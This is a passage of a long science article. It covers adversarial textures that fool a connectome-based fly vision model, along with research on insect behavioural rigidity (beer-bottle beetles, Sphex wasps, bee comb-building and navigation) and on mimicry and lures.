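In *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026) searched for such patterns in a computer model that Janne Lappalainen and colleagues published in 2024. The model, which the 2026 paper calls FlyNet, uses the fly's connectome, a map of the nerve cells in all or part of a brain and the connections between them. FlyNet has 45,669 simulated cells and about 1.5 million connections.

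The connectome shows which cells connect and how many contacts they make, but not how strong each contact is or how quickly each cell responds. The model represented these unknowns with 734 adjustable numbers, which were set by training it to work out how each part of the picture was moving in clips from an animated film. The training used no recordings from real flies, yet many of the model's cells came to respond much as the corresponding cells do in a fly.

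FlyNet includes T4 and T5 cells but not the looming-sensitive cells that they feed. The team instead trained a small network, called a decoder, to estimate, from the activity of all 5,768 T4 and T5 cells, the chance that an approaching object would hit the observer. No trained copy of FlyNet had the right preferences in all eight subtypes of T4 and T5, so the team took the best copy and replaced one subtype's settings with those from the second best.

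Each test video showed a sphere or a cube approaching in a straight line for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, either towards the observer or towards a point nearby. Its surface was black, white, chequered, wavy or random. The team then used the network's weights to search for a surface texture that would make the decoder predict a miss when the object was on course to hit. The texture was fixed to the object like paint, so it grew as the object approached.

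The search found textures that sharply reduced the model's accuracy. The drop can't be explained by how much these textures differed from the ones used to train the decoder. The team started from each deceptive texture and searched for the nearest one that restored the correct answer, and the textures they found were just as far from the training textures as the deceptive ones. These textures also restored accurate estimates of the object's position and velocity, which a separate decoder took from the same cells.

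The team also tested the model with reverse-phi, using ordinary textures and inverting the object's contrast at regular intervals. The predicted chance of a hit dropped sharply at each inversion and then recovered.

To compare this with the effect of the textures, they applied the Hassenstein–Reichardt formula to the videos. They used a delay of 80 milliseconds and pairs of neighbouring points, one nearer the centre of the view than the other. The average over all pairs is positive when a pattern expands and negative when it contracts. Both reverse-phi and the deceptive textures made the average negative, and by similar amounts when the textures were most deceptive.

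This could still have been a side effect of whatever was really misleading the network. The team therefore made new textures by minimising the correlation alone, without using the network. The network's predicted chance of a hit fell to about 0.3 for these textures but stayed above 0.8 for textures that maximised the correlation. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because both sets of textures came from the same kind of search and differed in the direction of the correlation. It shows that reversing the correlation is enough to hide a collision from the model, though other kinds of deceptive texture may exist.

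The activity of the T4 and T5 cells gives weaker support. Deceptive textures shifted it about 20% of the way from its normal pattern towards the reverse-phi pattern, but restored textures, which the decoder classified correctly, shifted it about 15%.

With the right timing, a texture that never changes can have the same effect as one that flips between light and dark. Suppose that light and dark bands are spreading outwards from A to B, which are a quarter of a cycle apart, and that three quarters of a cycle passes during the delay. By the end of the delay, a bright band that started at A has gone past B, and the dark band behind it has reached B. A(t − τ)·B(t) is then −1. The other product is zero, because B at the start and A at the end are both halfway between a bright band and a dark one. The output is therefore −1, even though the bands are moving from A to B. Wagon wheels in films can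 seem to turn backwards for a similar reason. This is the simplest way for a fixed texture to reverse the correlation, and the optimised textures may work differently.

### Cheap to run, but not hard to fool

FlyNet coped well with ordinary disturbances such as noise, flicker, shaking and fog. It also needs very little computation, using 0.186 billion arithmetic operations for a 100-frame video. RAFT, a standard network for estimating motion, uses 27,402 billion in its fullest version, about 147,000 times as many. RAFT normally receives a much sharper picture, but this explains only part of the gap, because a version trained on the same 721 sampling points as FlyNet still used 10,290 billion. These figures count arithmetic operations, so they can't be compared directly with the energy a fly uses to see.

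Evolution has had a long time to refine the fly's wiring, so that wiring might also make the model hard to fool. To test this, the team compared FlyNet with two control networks that had the same types of cell, the same input and the same kind of response over time, but lacked the fly's detailed pattern of connections. One had about five times as many connections as FlyNet. The team made the other by pruning that network to the same number of connections as FlyNet and then training it further.

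The table shows the networks' accuracy when the attacker could use their inner workings but could change the texture only by a limited total amount. Each accuracy is an average over a range of limits. The convolutional network is an ordinary image-processing network that applies the same small filters across the whole picture.

| Network | Operations (billions) | Average accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
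| FlyNet | 0.186 | 38% |
| Control with as many connections | 0.183 | 62% |
| Control with five times as many | 0.783 | 54% |
| Convolutional network | 78.8 | 39% |
| RAFT, fullest version | 27,402 | 77% |

The pruned control needed as little computation to run as FlyNet, so FlyNet's efficiency seems to come from having few connections rather than from how a fly arranges them. FlyNet was the least robust of the three fly-like networks under every type of attack. The results don't support the idea that a brain's wiring protects a network from adversarial inputs. They also don't prove that the fly's wiring makes a network easier to fool, because the pruned control had about 1.5 million adjustable parameters against FlyNet's 734, and the team tested only one trained copy of each network.

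### A check with fifty fly models

Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, tested up to 50 trained copies of the same fly model in a different way. For comparison, Dhawan trained 15 convolutional networks, in three sizes, on the same film and task. The smallest networks had as many trainable parameters as the fly model and its decoder combined.

In the main attack, a model estimates the direction of drifting stripes while a search procedure alters the brightness of each point in each frame. Dhawan measured how large these changes had to be to make the estimate wrong by more than 90°. The typical change needed was 0.21 to 0.27 of the stripes' contrast for the fly models and 0.13 to 0.25 for the convolutional networks. At the two higher contrasts, the fly models needed changes about twice as large as the smallest networks did. Most of this advantage disappeared against the larger networks, and the largest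 ones needed slightly larger changes than the fly models at the two lowest contrasts, where Dhawan tested only two of them. A modest advantage over one small network is therefore poor evidence that the fly's wiring helps resist the attack.

These perturbations are clearly visible. A cruder way to reverse the estimate is to add stripes that drift in the opposite direction, which takes changes of about half the contrast. For the fly models, the optimised perturbations were about twice as efficient. Random noise of the same size did not reverse the direction in any of 660 attempts.

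Dhawan also showed the models reverse-phi stripes like those Leonhardt and colleagues used with real flies. Among the fly models, 46 of 50 reversed when the pattern repeated every 30° and moved at about 99° per second. Only three did when the pattern was three times as wide and moved twice as fast. Real flies also stop reversing when wide stripes move fast, but this match is weak evidence that the model works as a fly does, because the convolutional networks behaved similarly. All ten small and medium networks reversed with the wide pattern at about 66° per second, and none did at the highest speed.

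The stripes themselves may be part of the reason. Swapping the colours of black and white stripes looks the same as moving the pattern by one stripe, so a pattern of 15° stripes that moves 4° right and swaps colours looks exactly as if it had moved 11° left. A network that matches each frame to the one before could reasonably output leftward motion. Dhawan's pattern had grey stripes between the others, which added a flicker across the whole scene but left this backward match in place. Reverse-phi with regular stripes can therefore reverse a network's output even if it contains nothing like a Hassenstein–Reichardt detector. The single spot in the worked example has no such backward match.

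The models and the fly differed more clearly in their responses to a stationary pattern. Its brightness changes gradually across 45° of the view, jumps back abruptly and repeats. Real flies turn as if the pattern were moving, but they turn much less when their T4 and T5 cells are silent. People also see motion in some still pictures, as the National Eye Institute's *Optical illusions explained in a fly's eyes* (2020) describes.

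Dhawan predicted that at least 35 of the 50 fly models would detect motion in the same direction as the fly, and that this direction would reverse when the pattern was reversed. For each version of the pattern, three models gave the right direction with a strong enough response, but no model did so for both versions. The typical response was between 2% and 3% of the response to real motion. The convolutional networks all failed the test too.

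Dhawan suggests the training may be responsible. In flies, the illusion probably arises because the channels for light and dark edges are slightly out of balance. Such an imbalance doesn't help a network estimate motion accurately, so training may remove it. Dhawan did not test this explanation. The simulation also left out eye movements and did not match the exact brightness levels the flies saw, and either difference could have weakened the effect.

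### Would the textures fool a real fly?

Garcia-Duran and colleagues attacked a model of the fly, and nobody has yet shown their textures to a real one. The textures may work on real flies too, since reverse-phi reverses the same correlation and makes flies turn the wrong way. But as the stationary pattern shows, a model can share one of the fly's illusions and lack another that depends on the same cells.

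The trained copies also differ from the fly, and from each other, in basic ways. Dhawan measured the preferred directions of the eight subtypes of T4 and T5 in each of the 50 copies. Of these 400 directions, 190 were within 45° of the direction in real flies, compared with 100 expected by chance. When Dhawan silenced T4 and T5, 40 copies lost most or all of their ability to estimate direction, but two were largely unaffected. Real flies with these cells silenced did not turn in response to moving stripes.

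An attack tuned to one fly model often fails on another with the same wiring. Perturbations just large enough to reverse the direction of motion detected by one model did the same to another only 15% of the time. Perturbations made under a larger, fixed size limit succeeded 61% of the time. A texture tuned to one model may well fail on an animal too.

The textures that Garcia-Duran and colleagues made from the correlation alone are better candidates because they don't depend on the settings of any one model. An experimenter could put them on a disc that grows as if approaching and count how often flies jump, using the textures that maximise the correlation as a control. If flies jumped less often at the textures that minimise the correlation, the model would have predicted a new weakness in a living animal. If they jumped equally often at both, the parts of the escape circuit that FlyNet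 leaves out, such as LC4 and LPLC2, might explain why.

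## How rigid insect behaviour is

Reverse-phi stripes can make a fly turn the wrong way, but this doesn't show that all insect behaviour is a set of fixed routines that run whatever the circumstances. Two stories have done a lot to spread that view. In one, male beetles try to mate with beer bottles, and in the other, a wasp inspects its burrow again and again because someone keeps moving its prey. Both have some basis in fact, but real wasps behave much less consistently than the wasp in the story.

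### Beetles on beer bottles

In September 1981 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw male jewel beetles at Dongara in Western Australia trying to mate with "stubbies", brown 375 ml beer bottles. Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle* describes the species, *Julodimorpha bakewelli*, as golden-brown and about 4 cm long. Males fly a metre or two above the ground, looking for the large, flightless females.

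KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) quotes the counts from the original report. After finding a male on one bottle, the two men found three more bottles, two of which had males on them. They then placed four bottles on open ground, and beetles came to two of them within 30 minutes. In total, they saw six males mount bottles. None left until the men removed it, and one held on while ants bit its genitals.

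Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, suggested that the beetles were attracted by the bottle's colour and by light reflected from small bumps in the glass, which resembled reflections from a beetle's pitted wing cases. The beetles ignored a wine bottle, but it differed from a stubby in several ways at once. Finding out which cue matters would require offering the beetles bottles that differ in only one cue.

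In Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, Gwynne explains that sperm takes little to produce, so an occasional mistake does a male little harm. This is the payoff rule from the first section, in a case where accepting the wrong thing usually matters little. But the harm can be greater. Rentz recalls that ants dragged beetles off the bottles, and that pieces of many beetles lay around the more attractive bottles.

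The two-page field note establishes that males of this species mount beer bottles and are slow to give up. It doesn't show how often they do so, because nobody counted the males that flew past. It also doesn't show that the bottle is a supernormal stimulus, as people often call it. That would mean the bottle draws a stronger response than a female does, and the test with four bottles offered the males no females to choose instead.

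### Bills, eggs and corrected data

The idea of a supernormal stimulus owes much to the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen. His book *The Study of Instinct* (1951) describes an oystercatcher, a wading bird, trying to sit on an artificial egg far larger than its own. Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at the red patch on a parent's yellow bill, but Tinbergen and his colleague Albert Perdeck reported in 1950 that the chicks pecked even more at a long, thin red rod with three white bands at the end. This result led Hailman, in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*, to include an extremely long, thin bill among the models for testing another species. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod might resemble a parent's bill as a crouching chick first sees it, but later experiments gave this explanation little support.

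In his best-known gull experiment, Tinbergen tested the patch itself by showing chicks cardboard heads whose bills had patches of different colours. The biologist Carel ten Cate went back to the original data and found that the chicks had pecked more at a black patch than at a red one, although textbooks often cite the result as a preference for red. Machteld (2013), a former student of ten Cate's, reproduces the summaries of his two papers on the subject. Tinbergen had attributed the preference for black to showing the red-patched head more often than the others, and he later adjusted the figures. A *Nature* news report by John Whitfield, quoted by Talpa in *The red spot*, describes how Tinbergen's later accounts left out the adjustment. He eventually described an experiment he had never done, in which chicks saw every head equally often.

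In 2009 ten Cate's group did both experiments with replicas of the heads. The red patch ranked first when they showed all the heads equally often, but when they showed the patch more often, the chicks lost interest in it and it did not rank first. Tinbergen was right about the chicks, though his own data had not shown it. The correction concerns a natural cue and does not affect the result with the red rod.

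An exaggerated signal doesn't always produce an exaggerated response. The begging calls of cuckoo chicks are thought to be supernormal. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (2025) tested them on barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom use as hosts, and predicted that the parents would bring more food. Neither parent brought more, and the males brought less.

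### Peak shift

Ordinary learning can make an animal prefer something it has never met. Suppose that it gets a reward at 50 on some scale, such as size or colour, and nothing at 40. It will respond most to 50 and less to values further away. Learning that 40 brings nothing suppresses its response to 40 and, less strongly, to values nearby. If both effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the suppression is half as strong as the response, the result at a value x is

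exp(−(x − 50)²/200) − 0.5·exp(−(x − 40)²/200)

| Value | Response due to reward | Suppression | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.607 | 0.500 | 0.107 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 0.303 | 0.697 |
| 53 | 0.956 | 0.215 | 0.741 |
| 60 | 0.607 | 0.068 | 0.539 |

The strongest response falls near 53, a value that never brought a reward. The reward curve is almost flat at its top, so moving from 50 to 53 lowers it only slightly, while the suppression falls by more. This effect, which psychologists call peak shift, depends on the two training values being close together. If the unrewarded value were 20 instead of 40, the peak would move by less than 0.2.

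Bees show the effect, though sometimes weakly. In *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* (2023), bumblebees learned that, in a series of six stimuli from A to F, C brought a reward and F did not. They then visited B, which was further from F, about as often as C, rather than clearly preferring B.

Peak shift could explain some supernormal stimuli, but probably not all of them. A newly hatched gull chick hasn't had time to learn what goes unrewarded, though natural selection might produce a similar curve by favouring chicks that ignore the wrong things. The shift is also limited in size. In the example, the response at 70 is only 0.13, so a much larger egg should appeal less than a normal one. A bird that prefers the giant egg may have a rule with no upper limit, such as favouring the largest egg available. Such a rule would do no harm as long as no real egg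 was that large.

### The wasp that repeats itself

Digger wasps stock a burrow with paralysed insects for their young to eat. In the popular story, a *Sphex* wasp drags a cricket to the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. Dean Wooldridge, an engineer who wrote about the brain, told this story in 1963 and said that this once happened forty times. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mindless routines. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story for 30 years, partly to ask whether people might also be sphexish in some less obvious way.

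In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the test to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who described it in 1879. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated it, and Gerard Baerends, Walter Teschner and Jane Brockmann did so later. The table gives their main results. A "repeat" means that the wasp fetched the prey back and went into the burrow again.

| Experimenter | Wasps | Result |
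|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | *Sphex flavipennis*, first colony | One wasp made 40 repeats, and Fabre's patience ran out first |
| Fabre, 1879 | Same species, second colony | Wasps pulled the cricket straight in, one of them after two or three repeats |
| The Peckhams, 1900 | One *Sphex ichneumoneus* | Pulled the prey straight in after at most seven repeats |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila campestris* | Up to 20 repeats |
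| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four repeats |
| Brockmann, 1985 | 31 *Sphex ichneumoneus* | 12 made all 15 possible repeats, 10 pulled the prey in sooner, 5 gave up looking for it and 4 did not finish for other reasons |

Endless repetition is therefore not the usual result, and it wasn't in Fabre's own tests either. But Brockmann's wasps don't look very flexible. Twelve of them lasted through all 15 repeats, more than broke out of the loop, and nobody knows when those 12 would have stopped. In a second test of 14 wasps, four stayed in the loop and five broke out.

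At the end of each full series, Brockmann put the prey exactly where the wasp had left it, and the wasp always pulled it in. A simple rule would explain this: if the prey is where the wasp left it, the wasp pulls it in, and otherwise the wasp puts it back and starts again. Brockmann thought the rule was sensible, because prey can easily get stuck if the wasp pulls it in the wrong way round. Teschner noticed that some wasps also need to go inside to turn round, so that they can come out head first and grab the prey. If one of these wasps skips the visit, it has to learn a new way of turning.

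Wasps on sandy slopes face a natural version of the test, because their caterpillars slide away. Teschner watched one wasp bring a caterpillar to her burrow six times and fail each time to grab it quickly enough after turning round. The seventh time, the wasp gripped it by the middle, dragged it above the entrance and braked it with her legs while she turned. This is a single observation, and the wasp may have found the solution by chance, but it is hard to reconcile with a routine that allows no variation.

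Baerends's wasps were even less like the ones in the story, although they repeated themselves up to 20 times. A female looks after several nests at once, each at a different stage. She visits a nest without bringing prey, and what she finds there determines how many caterpillars she brings over the rest of that day and sometimes the next. Baerends showed this by changing the number of caterpillars in plaster nests. The wasp doesn't need a plan to do this, since remembering one quantity for each nest might be enough. But she does need to remember which nest is which, and that is inconsistent with the story.

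### Why the story survived

Wooldridge's probable source was *The Science of Life* (1931), by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells. The paragraph that describes Fabre's forty repeats also reports that the Peckhams' wasp eventually pulled her prey straight in. Wooldridge omitted this and Fabre's name, which made the story harder to check. He also wrote for readers interested in computers and control systems, who knew little about wasps and could easily see the resemblance to a looping program.

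Keijzer suggests two further reasons why the story has persisted. The first is that it suits opposite theories of mind. Fabre, who rejected evolution, used it to separate instinct from real intelligence, while Dennett and Wooldridge used it to argue that intelligence can come from a mechanism, so neither side had much reason to question it. The second is that people quickly and intuitively sort things into agents and objects, and a wasp under an experimenter's complete control seems to switch from one to the other. Keijzer offers both as working ideas, and neither has much direct evidence. Some of the persistence may simply be because a wasp stuck in a loop makes a better story than 31 wasps with mixed results. Tinbergen's gull data also became tidier as he retold them.

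### Honeybees and the glass wall

Gallo and Chittka (2018), in *Cognitive Aspects of Comb-Building in the Honeybee?*, review much evidence that honeybees build comb flexibly, even though they repeat the same six-sided cell thousands of times. Bees make the cells for male larvae about 30% wider than those for workers, and they use five- and seven-sided cells to join two combs that don't line up. Learning seems to matter too. Bees that had grown up in round plastic cells still built hexagons, but their cells varied greatly in size and had irregular bases. The review also covers thermal imaging of the wax, which never gets hot enough to flow into hexagons by itself. This counts against a proposal that bees only build round tubes and the warm wax does the rest.

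Two centuries ago, the Swiss naturalist François Huber found that bees avoid attaching comb to glass if they can. They normally build downwards from the ceiling, but when he gave them a glass ceiling they built upwards from the floor. When the ceiling and floor were both glass, they built sideways from one wall towards the opposite one. Huber then covered the opposite wall with glass before the comb reached it. The bees turned the comb through 90° and attached it to wood instead, making the cells on the outside of the bend two to three times as wide as those on the inside. Gallo and Chittka estimate that the comb was at least 5 cm from the glass when Huber put it in, a distance that would have taken the bees at least half a day to build.

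The bees may have learned from the ceiling that wax sticks badly to glass and then avoided it, but Gallo and Chittka doubt that this fully explains their behaviour. The glass had wood behind it, so the bees may not have been able to see it, and many of the builders were facing into cells. Gallo and Chittka suggest that scouts might have felt the wall and somehow passed on what they found. Even then, they argue, the bees would have had to work out where the comb was heading, and no bee had faced this problem before.

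The novelty of the problem is weaker evidence than it seems, because hollow trees presumably contain surfaces that hold wax badly. A rule such as "build towards a surface that holds wax" would work for glass even though the rule evolved without it. To test whether the bees respond to the comb's future path, an experimenter could put the glass directly ahead of the comb in some hives and off to one side in others. If the comb turned only when the glass was in its way, simple avoidance would be a poor explanation. Gallo and Chittka call for someone to repeat Huber's experiments and record what individual bees do.

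### What bees learn from patterns

Bees can learn to use patterns they have never met in nature. In *How bumblebees manage conflicting information seen on arrival and departure from flowers* (2025), some bees saw horizontal bars as they arrived at a feeder. For one group of these bees, the pattern changed before they left. In later tests without a reward, both groups preferred bars tilted 22.5° from horizontal to bars tilted 22.5° from vertical. Their learning had therefore carried over to new patterns, and seeing a different pattern on departure had not erased it.

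This doesn't require an idea of "horizontal", because a response that peaks at the rewarded angle and falls away on either side, like the reward curve in the peak-shift example, would also favour the nearly horizontal bars. The same kind of curve complicates tests of counting. *Does quantity matter to a stingless bee?* describes bees that had learned to choose a picture with one element over a blank one. When later given a choice between one element and four, they performed at chance. Peak shift might have moved their preference towards larger numbers, away from the blank. The researchers thought this effect would be weak, since four is far from one, but it might have been enough to cancel out the bees' learned preference for one element.

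Gallo and Chittka cite more demanding tasks, including experiments in which bees learned to choose by whether two things were the same or different. A curve centred on one angle or one number can't explain success with new pairs of objects, because the bees have never been rewarded for either object. A simpler rule would have to compare the second object with a memory of the first. For example, the bee might respond less to something it has just seen.

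### Do bees have a map?

A honeybee can find its way home from places several hundred metres away, and biologists have argued for decades about how. *The cognitive map debate in insects* (Dhein, 2023) describes two positions. One is that the bee combines its memories into a single map-like memory, which it can consult when deciding where to go. The other is that several separate processes, such as keeping track of distance and direction or recognising a familiar view, together steer the bee, and none of them contains a map. The leading figures in the debate, Randolf Menzel and Rüdiger Wehner, trained under the same mentor and agreed in 1990 that neither ants nor honeybees have such a map, but Menzel later changed his mind about honeybees.

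Menzel's group tested one alternative to a cognitive map in *Way-finding in displaced clock-shifted bees proves bees use a cognitive map* (2014). A bee might store views of various landmarks, each with a homeward direction relative to the sun. Because the sun moves, the bee would need its internal clock to use these directions. The researchers disrupted the clock with an anaesthetic and released the bees away from the hive. The bees set off the wrong way, but once they discovered the mistake, they flew home as quickly and accurately as other bees. This is strong evidence against stored directions based on the sun. The biologist Fred Dyer told Scientific American that it did not establish that bees use a map, because they could have steered by features of the terrain, as a sailor steers by a beacon.

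More recent work uses the waggle dance, in which a returning forager's movements indicate the direction and distance of food. Menzel (2023), in *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees*, argues that bees interpret this information using a memory of the landscape. Wang, Mach and colleagues (2025), in *Waggle-dance-recruited honeybees expect landscape structures*, tested whether bees that follow a dance expect to see what the dancer saw. They trained a few bees to fly north along a gravel road to a feeder. They then caught bees that had followed the trained bees' dances, released them at one of three places and tracked them by radar.

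All 21 bees released at the hive began with the kind of straight flight the dance normally prompts, as did 19 of 24 released beside a similar road and 12 of 21 released at the edge of a grass field only 185 m from that road. The difference between the two remote sites was not statistically significant, but the bees' later searches differed more clearly. Bees released by the road searched mainly along it and another road nearby, while those released by the field mostly searched close to where they had started.

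Wang and colleagues conclude that the bees expected a road. A simpler rule might explain the behaviour equally well: fly in the direction the dance gave, and follow any line on the ground that runs roughly that way. To rule out a general habit of following roads, the team reanalysed earlier flights by bees from a hive more than 4 km away. Those bees did not follow the roads when released in the test area, but they also made no straight initial flights, so they may not have been using the dance at all. In another comparison, the dancers had reached their feeder across grass, and bees released on a north-running road did not search along it. The dance these bees had followed pointed about 69° away from north, so bees using the simpler rule would not have followed that road either.

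A better control would use dancers that fly north over grass to a feeder. The bees that follow their dances would then be released beside a north-running road. If they still search along the road, they don't need to expect one to do so. If they ignore it, the case for a remembered landscape becomes much stronger.

Other recent observations fit either position. In June 2026, Open Magazine's *Honey Bees Follow Personal Flight Routes With Incredible Precision, Study Finds* reported that individual bees repeat their own routes, often to within a few centimetres. They were most precise near a tree and varied more over a cornfield. A bee that matches what it sees to remembered views would fly like this, since a tree gives it more to match than a cornfield. So might a bee that uses landmarks to find its place on a map. We can't tell the two apart from repeated routes, because the map matters most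 when a bee has to take a path it has never flown.

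## Mimicry and lures

Many hoverflies have black and yellow bands like a wasp's but no sting. A bird that has learned to avoid wasps may avoid these flies too. The hoverfly is the mimic, the wasp is the model species and the bird is the receiver. Biologists call a harmless species' resemblance to a dangerous or foul-tasting one Batesian mimicry, after Henry Walter Bates, a nineteenth-century naturalist who studied Amazonian butterflies. Other mimics attract the receiver. Some predators look or smell like something their prey is searching for, and some orchids imitate female insects, so that males visit the flowers and carry their pollen.

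Species can also look alike without misleading predators about the danger. *The evolution of Müllerian mimicry* (Sherratt, 2008) reviews Fritz Müller's explanation of why well-defended species often share a warning pattern. Müller assumed that predators attack a fixed number of each distinct-looking kind in a season before they learn to avoid it. If that number is 100, two species lose 200 animals between them if they look different, but only 100 if they look the same.

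Whether a resemblance deceives depends on the receiver, so people's impressions can mislead. Grim (2013) quotes the biologist Wolfgang Wickler's view that deception occurs because "a stimulus and its meaning to the signal perceiver diverge". Divers had noticed that two small predatory reef fish, the butter hamlet and the black hamlet, each look like a fish harmless to the gobies and shrimp that hamlets eat. Pierotti, Wandycz and colleagues (*Aggressive mimicry in a coral reef fish*, 2020) measured the colours of all four fish, the light on the reef and the eyes of the prey, and calculated what the prey could tell apart. The goby probably has little colour vision, since its two types of colour receptor respond to almost the same light. The results supported mimicry by the butter hamlet but not by the black hamlet.

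### Lures that imitate flowers and mates

The orchid mantis has pastel colours and flattened, petal-like legs, and insects looking for food mistake it for a flower. White (2024), in *Deceptive pollinator lures benefit from physical and perceptual proximity to flowers*, measured how well a similar lure works in the jewelled spider of north-east Queensland. Females have bright yellow or white bands and catch mainly flies. White fixed yellow flowers to a pole and placed it either near or far from the webs of 48 yellow and 48 white spiders. The table gives the estimated number of insects each web caught per hour.

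| Spider | Flowers 60 cm away | Flowers 430 cm away |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow, matching the flowers | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| White | 2.5 | 1.8 |

Yellow and white spiders did equally well when the flowers were far away, so yellow is not a better colour in itself. Nearby flowers helped both, probably by bringing more insects to the area, and a matching colour added about one more catch per hour, though the statistical evidence for this extra benefit is modest. An insect that has been feeding at yellow flowers might also fly at the next yellow thing without otherwise mistaking it for a flower.

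Bolas spiders release an imitation of the scent female moths use to attract mates, then catch the males that follow it.

Sexually deceptive orchids also imitate mates, but for pollination rather than food. In 1999 Florian Schiestl and colleagues reported that the early spider orchid gives off the same compounds, in similar proportions, as the sex pheromone of females of the solitary bee *Andrena nigroaenea*. A male tries to mate with the flower, picks up pollen, and carries it to the next orchid that attracts him. White cites field studies in which specialised deceptive orchids received more visits when their mimicry was more accurate.

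As with the jewel beetles that mount beer bottles, an occasional mistake probably does a male bee less harm than ignoring a real female.

### Copying and exploiting a bias

The spider orchid closely copies a particular signal. Gull chicks pecked a red rod more than a parent's bill, even though the rod was a poor copy of a bill, because it exaggerated something they already responded to. Rubin and Kawahara treat these as separate kinds of deception, but it can be hard to tell which kind a given lure uses.

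Experiments that vary the receiver's experience show that some disguises depend partly on what the receiver has learned about the thing they copy. Rubin and Kawahara describe an experiment with ghost mantises, which look like dead leaves. The mantises caught more crickets when the crickets had already met dead leaves and found them harmless. Similarly, chicks that had met twigs were slower to approach twig-like caterpillars than chicks that had not.

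A deception that fools inexperienced animals doesn't necessarily exploit a general bias, because the animals may innately recognize the model species and mistake a close copy for it. *Birds select for higher mimetic accuracy* (Szabó, Váňová and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which mantises that had never met an ant avoided both ants and jumping spiders that imitate them.

Exaggerated mimics provide another way to test whether a receiver compares what it sees with a stored impression of the model species or follows a preference that has no upper limit. A mimic that exaggerates the model's features should do better than an exact match only in the second case. Pierotti and colleagues argue that selection can favour such "imperfect" mimics when an exaggerated cue is easier to recognise or remember. Many lures may exploit both stored impressions and open-ended preferences. White suggests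 that the jewelled spider benefits from an inborn attraction to conspicuous colours and probably also from what insects have learned at real flowers.

### Why a rough copy can be enough

Many hoverflies resemble wasps only roughly, and people can easily tell them apart. In *Imperfect Mimicry and the Limits of Natural Selection*, Kikuchi and Pfennig treat such imperfect resemblance as a challenge to mimicry theory, since one might expect birds to eat the worst mimics until only good ones remained.

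The payoff rule from the first section gives one answer. Suppose that a meal brings a bird 1 unit and attacking a wasp costs it 5. Attacking pays when the chance p that the insect is a mimic is greater than

5/(1 + 5) = 5/6, or about 83%

If the bird cannot tell wasps from their mimics at all, it should avoid every wasp-like insect unless mimics outnumber wasps by more than five to one.

A bird that can tell hoverflies from wasps fairly well may still do best to avoid both. Hoverflies have shorter antennae, but a bird may get only a quick look. Suppose it judges the antennae to be short on 90% of the flies and, by mistake, on 30% of the wasps. Among 100 flies and 100 wasps, it would judge 90 flies and 30 wasps to have short antennae. If the bird gains 1 unit of energy from each fly it attacks and loses 5 from each wasp, attacking all 120 of these insects would gain 90 units and lose 150.

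If attacking a wasp lost a predator only 2 units, the same attacks would gain 90 units and lose 60. The rule therefore predicts that a more dangerous model species protects less accurate mimics. Pike and Burman (2023), in *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics*, tested this with people, who had to tell artificial mimics from the patterns they imitated. Some received a mild electric shock for "attacking" the wrong pattern, and others only a vibration. The results fitted the prediction. In *How cognitive biases select for imperfect mimicry*, however, the penalty for a mistake made no difference to bumblebees' visits to artificial flowers, so not every receiver follows the rule closely.

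The threshold also depends on the benefit of eating the fly. If the fly is twice as large and brings 2 units, the threshold falls to 5/7, or 71%, and the same attacks gain 180 units and lose 150. Larger mimics should therefore need to be closer copies. *Mapping the evolution of accurate Batesian mimicry of social wasps in hoverflies* (Leavey, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) supports this. It compared 167 hoverflies and found that larger species had abdomens patterned more like a German wasp's. It also found that good wasp mimicry had evolved several times in hoverflies, and that some lineages may have lost it.

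Birds might also notice large flies more easily, which would produce the same trend. To score mimicry, Leavey and colleagues reduced each abdomen to light and dark areas and scaled all the pictures to the same height. Their score agreed well with other ratings of mimicry, but it leaves out colour and body size, and later experiments suggest that birds give these more weight than pattern.

The ratio of mimics to the model species is harder to check. *Frequency dependence shapes the adaptive landscape of imperfect Batesian mimicry*, a study of butterflies, notes that biologists have done little work on the ratios mimicry requires in natural populations.

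### Printing insects that never existed

Comparing living species shows only how receivers treat the mimics that have evolved. In *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025) made mimics that have not evolved. They photographed real flies and wasps from 36 angles, built a three-dimensional computer image of each, and gradually changed the shape, colour, pattern and size of one insect into those of another. They then printed the results life-size in coloured plastic.

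The first experiment used three series, each ending at the common wasp. The first began with a fly that doesn't look like a wasp, the second with a moderately good hoverfly mimic and the third with a very good one. Each series included forms 25%, 50% and 75% of the way to the wasp. To people, the best of these looked considerably more like a wasp than any living hoverfly does.

The predators were wild great tits in a wood near Cambridge. The team set out trays of small dishes, each with an insect printed on its lid. During training, dishes showing the non-mimetic fly held a mealworm and dishes showing the wasp were empty. The birds showed no preference on the first day, when 47% of the first 15 dishes they opened at each feeder showed the fly. After three weeks the figure was 88%.

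The team then added the other forms, all with mealworms, and recorded the order in which the birds opened the dishes. From the start, the birds chose the least wasp-like insects first. They improved with practice, and after about ten days they opened every kind of mimic significantly earlier than the wasps, including the forms that were 75% of the way to looking like a wasp. The more wasp-like an insect was, the later the birds tended to open its dish.

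Great tits can therefore see differences finer than those between wasps and the best living hoverflies. This counts against the idea that rough mimics survive because birds cannot tell them from wasps. But the conditions favoured the birds, which could compare motionless insects side by side for weeks and lost only a little time when they opened a wasp's dish. By the payoff rule, a bird should readily test doubtful insects when mistakes do so little harm. A sting might make the same bird avoid insects that it can tell from wasps.

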